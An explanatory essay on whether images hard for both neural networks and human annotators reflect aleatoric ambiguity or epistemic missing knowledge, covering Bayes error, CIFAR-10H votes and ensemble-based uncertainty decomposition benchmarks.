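# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as an explanation for images that are hard for both neural networks and human annotators

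## Two kinds of uncertainty and the question of hard images

Image classification means sorting pictures into a fixed list of categories. Neural networks, programs that learn the task from examples, do it well, and so do people, but some pictures are hard for both. Suppose someone shrinks a photograph of a small furry animal to 32 by 32 pixels, so that the ears become two smudges and the muzzle a few brown squares. The picture's official label is "cat", but a network that gets most pictures right labels it "dog". Of fifty people who look at it, thirty choose "cat" and twenty choose "dog". Why is this picture hard for both the network and the people?

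The image may not contain enough information to determine the label. At that size, some cats and some dogs produce nearly the same pattern of pixels, and nobody could tell them apart from the pixels alone. This kind of uncertainty is called *aleatoric* (or "aleatory"), and it remains however much anyone learns, because the input fits more than one label. Alternatively, the image may contain enough information, but the network and twenty of the people did not know enough to identify the animal. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called *epistemic*, and more data, training or expertise could reduce it.

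### What more rolls of a die can teach

Aleatoric uncertainty takes its name from *alea*, the Latin word for dice, and dice are still the easiest way to see how it differs from epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knows that a die is fair knows all there is to know about its chances, which are one in six for each face. A million further rolls would not improve their guess about the next one. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, in *Aleatory Uncertainty and the River Rubicon*, describes this as a case of zero epistemic uncertainty in which the outcome is still uncertain.

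If a die may be loaded, a gambler doesn't know before the first roll how often it lands on six, but can learn this by rolling it. If the true rate is one in four, the share of sixes in 100 rolls will typically miss that rate by about four percentage points, and the share in 10,000 rolls by about 0.4. More rolls shrink the gambler's epistemic uncertainty about the bias towards zero, but they don't remove the uncertainty about the next roll, because a die known to land on six a quarter of the time still lands on something else three quarters of the time. This aleatoric uncertainty disappears only when the bias is extreme, as with a die that always lands on six. Even then, a person who has never seen that die rolled may be just as unsure of the first throw as of a throw of a fair die.

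Uncertainties of the same size can differ in kind. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may give even odds on both, but can settle the second by looking in a dictionary. The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. In an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while having too little data to trust the figure.

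Even the fair die is not a simple example. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that a person who could measure its position and spin as it left the hand could predict the face. Researchers also still dispute the definitions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual equation of "epistemic" with "reducible by more data". The working definitions above are enough to start with for the blurred animal, as long as we remember that they take the picture as given.

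### Classifiers, labels and the people who supply them

A *classifier* is a rule that takes an input, here the colour values of the pixels, and returns a label. A network learns such a rule from a *training set* of labelled pictures. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs agree well with the labels. The network can then process new pictures. It outputs a set of *predicted probabilities*, one for each category, that add up to one. For the blurred animal, these might be 0.7 for dog, 0.25 for cat and the remainder spread over the other categories. The network's answer is the category with the highest probability.

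The predicted probabilities estimate the *label distribution*, written p(y|x), which is the probability of each label y given the input x. If 60% of all photographs that would shrink to these same pixels show cats, p(cat|x) is 0.6. The animal in front of the camera either was a cat or wasn't, but the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric because the definition holds the pixels fixed, and studying other pictures will not add detail to this one. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, likewise says that someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if several labels remained possible. A classifier with that knowledge would answer "cat" and be wrong on 40% of such pictures. Unavoidable errors like these make up the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach given only the input.

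Real networks can be far from this ideal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image network from 2019, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and "stone wall" with 88%. So a high probability doesn't prove that a picture is clear. A network that has learned little will also split its probabilities evenly on clear pictures, so an even split doesn't prove ambiguity.

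Most training sets contain *hard labels*, each of which names a single class, rather than label distributions. A *soft label* gives a probability to each class, such as 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) write that the "true" category in the standard image collections is either the most common choice among human labellers or a decision by the collection's creators. They observe that keeping only the most common choice is the best estimate only if every other category has a probability of zero for that picture. Labelling the blurred animal "cat" discards twenty votes and makes the network's "dog" simply an error, although two people in five gave the same answer.

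To replace the lost votes for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat and dog, Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty judgments on each of the 10,000 pictures in its test set. The low resolution helped, because people make so few mistakes on sharp pictures of distinct categories that fifty votes would reveal little. The share of annotators who chose each label for a picture is its *human label distribution*, which Peterson and colleagues treat as an estimate of p(y|x). The argument about hard images depends heavily on this estimate, which is sound to the extent that annotators see whatever there is to see in a picture. Where they miss something, their votes reflect both the picture's ambiguity and gaps in their own knowledge.

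The annotators in that study, and in much of the research on how people disagree about pictures, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that ran from 2005 until Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Researchers and companies posted jobs such as answering a survey or naming the object in a photograph, and workers picked the ones they wanted, usually for a few cents each. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, a worker sorted 200 pictures in about 15 minutes and earned $1.50. Researchers and companies could set a qualifying test, but otherwise the workers were whoever chose the job, and most were in the United States. They can't be assumed to have been able to tell similar species or breeds apart, but they knew cats and dogs, which is one reason to take their disagreement about a blurred animal seriously as a sign of ambiguity.

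### From games of chance to machine learning

The distinction between two kinds of uncertainty is about as old as the mathematics of probability. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, trace it to the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Their probabilities were about outcomes that vary from one play to the next. Shortly afterwards, Pascal presented belief in God as a wager, in which the uncertainty was about a fact that either holds or does not. The philosopher Ian Hacking described this double meaning of probability in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). The double meaning remains in the division between frequentist statisticians, who treat a probability as the long-run frequency of an event, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief.

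Risk analysts put the distinction to practical use, since anyone responsible for a dangerous installation would like to know which doubts further study could remove. For example, *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* explains how analysts studied the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in the United States. They separated the chance disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years from their own lack of precise knowledge about many of the inputs to the calculation. Also in 1996, Stephen Hora, whom Gruber and colleagues cite for the proposal that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, warned that a clean separation is often impossible. A US National Academies panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard raised a similar concern in *Treatment of Uncertainty*. It accepted that more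 data and research reduce only epistemic uncertainty, but found that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which earthquake model the analyst picks. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) defined the distinction in practical terms, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatoric if the modeller does not.

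The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" reached machine learning in the 2010s. Robin Senge and colleagues used them in 2014 in work on medical decisions, and Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied them to networks that label every pixel of a scene or estimate its distance from the camera. Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. Gruber and colleagues note that the knowledge Hora had in mind could include expertise and additional measurements, whereas researchers who work with large neural networks tend to assume that only the right parameter values are missing and that more training data will supply them. The older, wider sense suits human annotators better, because a person who mistakes a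 lynx for a house cat may need one sentence of explanation, and more labelled pictures are not an obvious substitute.

### How people handle the two kinds

The National Academies panel thought that the kind of uncertainty should not change a rational person's attitude to a simple bet. The uncertainty about a coin toss is all aleatoric before the toss and becomes epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but the amount stays the same. People behave differently in practice. Fox and Ulkumen review an experiment by Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen (1990) in which participants preferred guessing the roll of a die before the throw to guessing it afterwards, with the result still hidden.

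Children make a similar distinction. In a 2006 study by Elizabeth Robinson and colleagues, children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through an orange door if it was orange and a green door if it was green. While the block was still in the bag, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had already drawn the block and was hiding it, most put a tray only under the door they guessed. Adults mark the difference in speech. Fox and Ulkumen report that people tend to say "I am 90% sure" when the doubt concerns their own knowledge and "there's a 90% chance" when it concerns a variable outcome. People also claim certainty more readily in the first case. In a 1987 experiment by David Ronis and Frank Yates, participants declared complete certainty more than fifteen times as often about general knowledge questions as about upcoming basketball games.

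An annotator looking at the blurred animal is in the same position as the child after the draw, because the animal is already either a cat or a dog. If the findings carry over to photographs, annotators will tend to settle on one answer and feel surer of it than the pixels warrant. The usual labelling task accepts only a single click, so it does not record how sure they were. A split of thirty votes for "cat" and twenty for "dog" therefore fits two different accounts of why the picture is hard. All fifty people could have seen a toss-up, or thirty could have been certain of one answer and twenty certain of the other, with some of them having missed a telling detail.

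The aleatoric explanation is that networks misclassify hard images and people disagree about them because the images fit more than one label, so no further training or expertise would determine the right one. The epistemic explanation is that the images contain enough information to determine the label, but the networks, the people or both lack knowledge they could have had.

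## How ambiguity and missing knowledge each produce errors

### The floor and the excess

A classifier has to give every picture a single label. For the blurred animal, "cat" is wrong 40% of the time, "dog" 60% of the time, and "frog" nearly always. The most probable label is wrong least often, so the lowest possible error on one picture is 1 minus the largest p(y|x). The average of this number over all pictures is called the Bayes error, or the floor. With only two categories, the lowest possible error on a picture is the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is never more than a half.

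*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) splits a classifier's probability of error on a single input into two parts. The first is the lowest error probability that any classifier could achieve on that input. It depends only on the data and corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the excess over this minimum, which arises when the classifier picks a less probable label and is a measure of its epistemic uncertainty. If a blurred animal has a 0.6 probability of being a cat and a 0.4 probability of being a dog, a network that labels it "dog" has an error probability of 0.6, of which 0.4 is the minimum and 0.2 is the excess. Further training might change the label to "cat" and remove the 0.2, but the 0.4 would remain.

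Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two sources of the excess. The type of classifier may be too simple to express the ideal rule, or the training set may be too small to identify the best rule it can express. Neural networks can express almost any rule, so for them the shortage of data matters most. More data should therefore reduce the excess, and *DEUP* (2021) cites a result that the smallest excess attainable by learning approaches zero as the training set grows without limit.

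Ignorance adds to the error count only when it changes the network's answer. If a picture has a 0.6 probability of showing a cat, a network that estimates 0.51 and one that estimates 0.99 are both wrong about the probability, but both answer "cat", so neither has any excess error. The effect of ignorance also depends on how ambiguous the picture is. At a true probability of 0.6, a small misjudgement is enough to change the answer, but the change adds only 0.2 to the chance of error. At 0.99, only a large misjudgement changes the answer, and the change adds 0.98.

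### Why good classifiers fail on the same pictures

Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures has 9,000 clear ones, with a minimum error rate of 1%, and 1,000 ambiguous ones, with a minimum error rate of 30%. On average, the best possible classifier will get 90 of the clear pictures and 300 of the ambiguous ones wrong. Its error rate is 3.9%, and the ambiguous pictures account for about 77% of these unavoidable errors. This share is lower for a weaker network. If it makes another 200 avoidable errors, spread evenly over the collection, the ambiguous pictures account for 320 of its 590 errors, or 54%.

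Two classifiers built separately by different teams will agree on every one of the same pictures if both always pick the most probable label. When both answer "cat" and the recorded label is "dog", both are wrong, so they share all 390 errors. Two classifiers with the same accuracy but independent errors would share only about 15 (3.9% of 3.9% of the pictures). Error consistency is therefore as high as it can be, although neither classifier lacks any knowledge that would help. The core of the aleatoric explanation is that networks give the same wrong answers because the most probable label for an ambiguous picture is sometimes not the recorded one.

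Ambiguity alone doesn't make annotators disagree. If fifty annotators all saw that "cat" was somewhat more probable, and all wanted to be right, they would all click "cat", and nobody would notice from the vote that the picture was ambiguous. A 30-20 split requires something that differs between annotators, such as slightly different impressions of the smudges, or plain guessing. Suppose the animal has a 0.6 probability of being a cat, and each annotator picks "cat" with a probability of 0.6 regardless of what the animal really is. Each is then wrong 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), compared with 40% if they always answered "cat". So when an ambiguous picture divides people, some of their errors are excess too.

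CIFAR-10H, the set of votes that Peterson and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, gives a rough estimate of the lowest possible error rate on a real dataset. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that an image's most popular label received 95.44% of the votes on average. If the vote shares equalled p(y|x), and each recorded label were a random draw from them, no classifier could have an error rate below about 4.6%.

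### When the recorded label is the majority answer

That calculation assumes that an ambiguous picture sometimes has the less probable label. But many datasets record only the majority answer, so with enough votes, every picture that 60% of people call a cat is labeled "cat". The picture is still ambiguous, but its recorded label is no longer in doubt. A classifier that has learned which answer most people give will label it correctly, however divided they are. If a network still labels the picture "dog", it has failed to learn the majority answer, and ambiguity alone does not explain the error. Ambiguity may have made that answer harder to learn, but the error still comes from missing knowledge.

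The argument weakens when votes are few or nearly even, because chance then helps decide the majority. If each of fifty people picks "cat" with a probability of 0.6, "dog" still wins outright about 6% of the time. Majority voting therefore lowers the error floor for this picture from 40% to roughly 6%, but it hardly lowers the floor for a picture with exactly even support.

The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for pictures of each category, shrank them, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones, so the labels are neither majority votes nor random draws from people's answers. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, compared the error floor for CIFAR-10 with the performance of real networks. They merged the ten categories into two groups in four ways (animals against artefacts, for example), and estimated the floor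 as the average share of CIFAR-10H votes that went to the less popular group for each image. The best network they tried, a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimated floor under all four groupings, which should be impossible.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had fitted too closely to the familiar test pictures, some of which have near-copies in the training set. Its error rose on a version of the test set without those copies, and rose further on a newly collected test set, but stayed below the floor. They then replaced the recorded label for each picture with one drawn at random from its votes, and did this twenty times. With the pictures and the network's answers unchanged, the new labels alone raised its error to the floor set by ambiguity, or slightly above it.

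The small number of votes can't explain why the estimated floor was too high for the original labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that having few votes makes the estimate too low on average. (Fifty votes on a perfectly even picture might come out 27 to 23, which suggests a floor of 46% when the true one is 50%.) They conclude that the votes themselves are a distorted measure. The annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and were less sure than the recorded labels warranted. When the Vision Transformer only had to tell animals from everything else, it got 0.05% of the test pictures wrong, or five in 10,000. For this coarse distinction, at least, the pixels held nearly all the information needed, so the annotators' disagreement about it must have come mostly from something other than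 ambiguity, such as gaps in what they could recognise or careless clicks. We can infer little from this result about telling a blurred cat from a blurred dog, since both are animals.

Annotators' votes can make the aleatoric explanation look stronger than it is, because a minimum error rate estimated from votes counts every split vote, whatever caused the split. Ishida and colleagues also had people label the test pictures of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing, and again merged the categories into two groups. The votes implied a minimum error rate of 3.478%, and a network erred on 3.852% of labels drawn from them. By this measure, about nine tenths of the network's errors were unavoidable. However, annotators who misunderstood the category names would have raised the estimated minimum just as blurred pictures do.

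Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example of the same confusion. Two classes are equally common, and anyone with the right knowledge could tell them apart perfectly, but a labeller gives every picture a 50% chance of belonging to each. These probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that they match the actual frequencies, since half of the pictures do belong to each class. Yet the error floor estimated from them is 50%, when the true floor is zero, because the labeller's total ignorance produces the same probabilities as total ambiguity would.

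### How missing knowledge produces shared errors

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with two clouds of points, one for each class. Many lines separate the clouds equally well, and they differ only in how they classify the empty space where there are no training examples. The data do not determine which line is right, so a network's answer in that space depends partly on chance.

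An unusual pose can put a picture in a region with few or no training examples. One example is a sharp photograph, taken from directly above, of a dog asleep on its back. If nearly all the dogs in a training set stand or sit facing the camera, rules that work equally well on those dogs may give different answers for this one. People have seen dogs from more angles, but an annotator who spends four or five seconds on each picture may hesitate as well. The photograph contains everything needed to identify the animal, so the irreducible error is close to zero. The pose is hard for both because it is rare in photographs and perhaps also in everyday life. Rarity can matter even after a great deal of experience. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a self-driving car that killed its driver, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing, in a crash that other researchers attributed to extremely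 rare circumstances.

Unfamiliar classes can have the same effect. Annotators who have never learned how a lynx differs from a house cat will guess, and their guesses will differ, although a zoologist would answer at once. A network with only three lynxes in its training set will do little better than these annotators. In some applications, new classes also appear over time, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, and older training sets cannot contain examples of them.

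A third possibility is that people and networks both overlook the decisive cue. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish cues that determine the label, such as the body of a car, from cues that tend to accompany it, such as a highway in the background. Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from relying on the highway, because doing so works on the training pictures. A network that relies on furniture might label a fox on a sofa "dog", and so might a person who glances at the picture for a few seconds. The blurred animal could be another such case. Suppose the distance between the two smudges, compared with the width of the muzzle, reliably separates cats from dogs even at 32 by 32 pixels, but hardly anyone has noticed. Then p(cat|x) is close to 1, the floor is close to zero, and the 30-20 split reflects only how few people use the cue. Another thousand votes from the same kind of annotator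 would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't reveal its cause.

Mistakes can also pass from people to networks through the training labels. Gruber and colleagues show that, with two classes, a model trained on faulty labels learns the true probability of a class plus the probability of falsely assigning that class, minus the probability of falsely withholding it. The two kinds of mistake rarely cancel out, and a larger sample does not remove the resulting bias. If most annotators call lynxes house cats, the network will learn to do the same. If the test labels also come from a majority of similar annotators, the shared mistake will count as correct.

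### What each explanation predicts

A picture is hard for people if annotators disagree about it, and hard for networks if good networks fail to predict its recorded label. The table shows what to expect under each explanation in the four possible cases.

| Hard for | If ambiguity is the cause | If missing knowledge is the cause | Effect of more data, training or expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and networks | Expected, when recorded labels vary as p(y\|x) does | Expected, when both lack the same knowledge | Under ambiguity, errors stop falling at the floor and experts stay divided. Under missing knowledge, errors fall towards zero and experts agree |
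| People only | Expected, when recorded labels follow the majority answer | Expected, when networks use information that annotators miss | Expertise unites the annotators only if they lacked knowledge |
| Networks only | Not expected, because a unanimous vote suggests a floor near zero | Expected, when the training set lacks similar pictures | More training pictures remove the errors |
| Neither | Expected for clear pictures | Expected when both know enough, or when both share a mistake with the recorded label | Little, unless an expert exposes a shared mistake |

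Images that are hard only for networks are the clearest evidence for missing knowledge. Either ambiguity or missing knowledge could explain why an image is hard only for people, and which explanation fits better depends on where the recorded labels came from.

One way to test why some pictures are hard for both networks and people is to train the network on many more pictures like them. Errors caused by missing knowledge should then decline. Errors caused by ambiguity should persist because, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, extra data only give the network more near-identical pictures with different labels. However, if the recorded labels are majority answers, a network can improve on ambiguous pictures by learning what most people say, so a fall in its errors would not rule out ambiguity. A halt in progress would not prove ambiguity either, since a bias in the training labels would also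 produce one.

In a sharper test, researchers would train people. They would collect a hundred shrunken pictures that each split annotators about 60 to 40, and whose full-sized originals show what the animal was. They would then teach a new group of annotators every cue that experts can think of. If the pictures are as ambiguous as the votes suggest, nobody can expect to get more than about 60 right. A group that reliably got 90 right would show that the pixels contained the answer and that the earlier annotators had missed it. Researchers would have to score answers against the true animal, because a lesson could also make everyone agree on the wrong one. A failed lesson would be less conclusive, because the pictures may be ambiguous or the experts may not have found the cue yet.

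Sometimes annotators disagree because the question is unclear, not the picture. Mucsányi and colleagues show a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection whose usual version has a thousand categories. Its official label is "desk", but the desk also holds a screen and a coffee mug, which are categories too. Asking for the largest object might get annotators to agree without teaching them anything about desks. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) therefore divides the floor, the error that even the best possible classifier would make, into a part that a clearer question would remove and a residual part. A better classifier reduces only the excess above the floor, and the only way to avoid the residual risk is to decline to answer. "Is this a cat or a dog?" is already a clear question, so if the blurred animal is ambiguous, that ambiguity is residual.

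A single round of labelling includes none of these tests, and its error counts can't show whether ambiguity or missing knowledge made the pictures hard, even when networks and annotators struggle with the same ones. Suppose every picture in the collection of 10,000 now contains enough information to determine its label, so the lowest possible error rate is zero. A network gets 1% of the 9,000 familiar pictures wrong and 30% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It makes 390 errors, 300 of them on the unfamiliar pictures, which are the same counts as for the ideal classifier in the ambiguous collection. Another network with the same gaps in its training may make the same errors. Even if the two networks' errors were independent within each group of pictures, they would share about 91, six times as many as expected from their overall accuracies alone. Annotators with similar gaps would also disagree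 about the same 1,000 pictures.

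## How a network's uncertainty is split in two, and whether the split works

Counting errors ignores the predicted probabilities, which make up most of a network's output. One network's probabilities can't show whether a picture is hard because it is ambiguous or because the network was poorly trained, but comparing several networks' predictions for the same picture might.

### Two numbers from one set of predictions

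An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Its members are usually trained on the same pictures and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the pictures. Where the training pictures leave the answer open, the members' answers will differ by chance, so disagreement between them can measure missing knowledge. If every member gives even odds, the uncertainty more likely comes from the picture itself. *JUCAL* compares this case to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis.

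The usual way to calculate the split starts with *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed, and its unit is the bit. A prediction that gives 100% to one category has an entropy of zero. With two categories, the maximum is 1 bit, at 50/50, and a 90/10 prediction has 0.47 bits.

Suppose an ensemble has M members, whose predictions for one picture are p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. Then

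H(p̄) = (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + D

where H stands for entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers call the members' average entropy the aleatoric part, and the remainder D the epistemic part. D is never negative, because the entropy of an average prediction is at least as high as the average entropy. It equals the number of bits someone would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member made the prediction.

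The table works this out for two members choosing between cat and dog.

| Member 1 (cat/dog) | Member 2 (cat/dog) | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The average prediction is the same in the first two rows, so the average alone cannot distinguish members that are each undecided from members that confidently disagree. In the third row, the members' entropies are 0.47 and 1, which average 0.73, and the total is 0.15 higher.

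Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use *Monte Carlo dropout* instead. They run a single network many times on the same picture, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the two terms measure what their names suggest. If all the members have learned too little and give 50/50 on a sharp photograph of a cat, the formula gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. If they all give 100% to "house cat" for a lynx, it gives zero for both. Such shared mistakes do happen. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight networks on FER+, a collection of small grey photographs of faces, with each expression labelled by up to ten people. On 1,195 of the 3,572 test faces, all eight networks gave the same answer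 although the annotators disagreed, and 103 of those unanimous answers were wrong.

A high aleatoric term also limits how large the epistemic term can be. With two categories, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit, so when the members' average entropy (the aleatoric term) is close to 1, their disagreement can add very little. Two members that give "cat" 60% and 40% differ by 20 percentage points, which yields 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Two members at 99% and 79% differ by just as much, but yield 0.09 bits. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) demonstrates the effect on artificial data that are noisy on one side and clean on the other. Monte Carlo dropout underestimated epistemic uncertainty on the noisy side.

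### Street scenes

Much of the confidence in the split comes from a few pictures that Kendall and Gal published in 2017. Their network assigned one of eleven classes to every pixel of photographs from CamVid, a collection of 367 training and 233 test images of roads by day and at dusk. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with dropout. For aleatoric uncertainty, they gave the network an extra output that estimates how noisy the correct answer is at each pixel, instead of using the entropy formula.

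The network learns to estimate the noise without being given the correct amount. In the version that estimates distances, the penalty at each pixel is the size of the error divided by the noise estimate, plus the logarithm of that estimate. A higher noise estimate shrinks the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the total penalty only at pixels where the errors stay large. Kendall and Gal adapted the same idea to classification.

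The resulting maps match the intuition well. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest along the outlines of objects, where the labels are noisy. Epistemic uncertainty rose in one scene where the network failed to pick out the footpath. Kendall and Gal also found that accounting for aleatoric uncertainty improved the labelling of street scenes more than accounting for epistemic uncertainty did. They took this to mean that large datasets remove most of the epistemic kind. They argued that epistemic uncertainty is still needed to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify. However, the maps could look right in a few scenes even if the two estimates rise and fall together almost everywhere else.

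### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested whether the two estimates measure different things in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty and compared all of them on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet, where one needed too much memory. On ImageNet they gave every method the same pretrained network, trained it for another 50 passes through the data, and repeated the final runs five times with different random seeds. The entropy formula applies to twelve of the eighteen methods, because these produce either several predictions per picture or a distribution of predictions. The twelve include ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a method built on Kendall and Gal's design.

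If the split works, some pictures should have a high aleatoric and a low epistemic estimate, and others the reverse. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this with the *rank correlation*, which measures how similarly two scores order the same pictures, on a scale from -1 to 1. For the twelve methods on ImageNet, the correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Another formula for splitting uncertainty, the Bregman decomposition, gave similar results. Adding corrupted pictures, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, lowered the correlations on ImageNet only slightly.

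Mucsányi and colleagues then compared each method's scores with an outside standard for each kind of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used *vote entropy*, the entropy of the labels that several annotators gave to one picture. It is zero when the annotators all agree. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation with vote entropy on ImageNet was between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible correlation is below 1 because many pictures have the same vote entropy, but nobody knows how far below.

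They used out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on, as the standard for epistemic uncertainty. They corrupted half of the test pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, enough to cut accuracy by 27%, and checked whether the damaged pictures got higher uncertainty scores than the intact ones. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were nearly useless as a guide to what each estimate would detect. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at finding the damaged pictures, and the epistemic estimate did notably well at predicting which pictures divide annotators. *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking the whole classification, cites these results in concluding that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be split exactly.

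The Mahalanobis method, named after a statistical measure of distance, behaved differently from the others. At several stages inside the network, it measures how far a picture's internal representation lies from the nearest class average of the training pictures, instead of using the spread of the predictions. It was the best method at finding corrupted pictures, and its scores had no correlation with the annotators' votes. Mucsányi and colleagues combined it with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and got a pair of estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15. They see this as the most promising route to a real separation. However, the Mahalanobis method had the advantage of being the only one trained on pictures corrupted as severely as those in the test, and its lead disappeared at the next level of severity.

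### How much correlation belongs there

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated because the uncertainties themselves are correlated. Some correlation is likely, since ambiguity makes p(y|x) harder to learn. If 99% of pictures of a certain kind show cats, a share estimated from 100 labels will typically be off by about one percentage point, compared with about five points if the true share is 60%. People and networks will therefore often be most uncertain about the label distribution where it is most spread out. ImageNet also contains relatively few ambiguous pictures, so networks have less data to learn from in those cases.

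Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating each method's epistemic estimate, taken from the Bregman decomposition, with the annotators' vote entropy instead of the method's own aleatoric estimate. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was at most 0.45. They concluded that correlations of 0.78 and above result from a flaw in the formulas. Both estimates are computed from the same set of probabilities, which limits how much they can differ.

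Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues dispute this reading in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). They define epistemic uncertainty as *regret*, the part of a network's expected loss that an ideal predictor would avoid. To compute it, they treat the distribution of annotators' votes as the true p(y|x). On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret had a correlation of 0.87, so a method that estimated both perfectly would fail a test that requires a low correlation.

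The unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45 in one paper and 0.87 in another. The datasets differ, but the definitions probably matter more. The 0.45 figure covers only the disagreement between predictions. Regret also includes the mistakes that all predictions share, which Mucsányi and colleagues treat as a separate term called bias. In their data, this bias correlated with vote entropy at 0.45 to 0.52 on ImageNet and more than 0.59 on CIFAR-10. They concede that on CIFAR-10 the two may be impossible to separate with any estimator.

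Ordinary training makes such a link likely. A network trained on hard labels may give 99% to "cat" for a picture that only 60% of annotators call a cat. "Cat" is still the best answer, so the network has no excess error as defined in the previous section. But Paplhám and colleagues' main measure penalises wrong probabilities as well as wrong answers, and by that measure the network has a large regret on exactly the pictures that divide people. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the expected loss of the median method. Much of that regret can come from overconfidence in right answers, so the figure does not mean that better training could prevent 69% of the wrong ones.

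So the high correlations alone don't prove that the split fails. They would be appropriate if the epistemic estimate tracked regret, but too high if it tracked only disagreement, which is what the formula computes. Paplhám and colleagues found few datasets that could settle the question, because on most of them, ranking the images by regret gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total loss. On two datasets where the orders clearly differ, and where a second estimate could therefore help, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal order than its best single estimate did.

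They also question whether damaged pictures, or pictures from other collections, are a good test of epistemic uncertainty. They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well each detected regret, and again by how well each detected pictures from other collections. The two rankings correlated at only 0.18 for similar collections and 0.04 for very different ones. A picture can be unlike the training set and still easy to label, so the Mahalanobis method's success shows that it detects corruption, which may or may not coincide with ignorance about the label.

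Another approach is to generate data for which the true uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took thirteen real tables of measurements and generated new values to be predicted, with known noise. They could then work out how much anyone could know about each value after seeing the training data. The true noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and the true remaining spread of plausible answers (epistemic uncertainty) had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for an ensemble of networks, which is no higher than the true correlation, but it was far too high for some other methods and reached 1.00 for one. Across the seventeen methods, the estimates' rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from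 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

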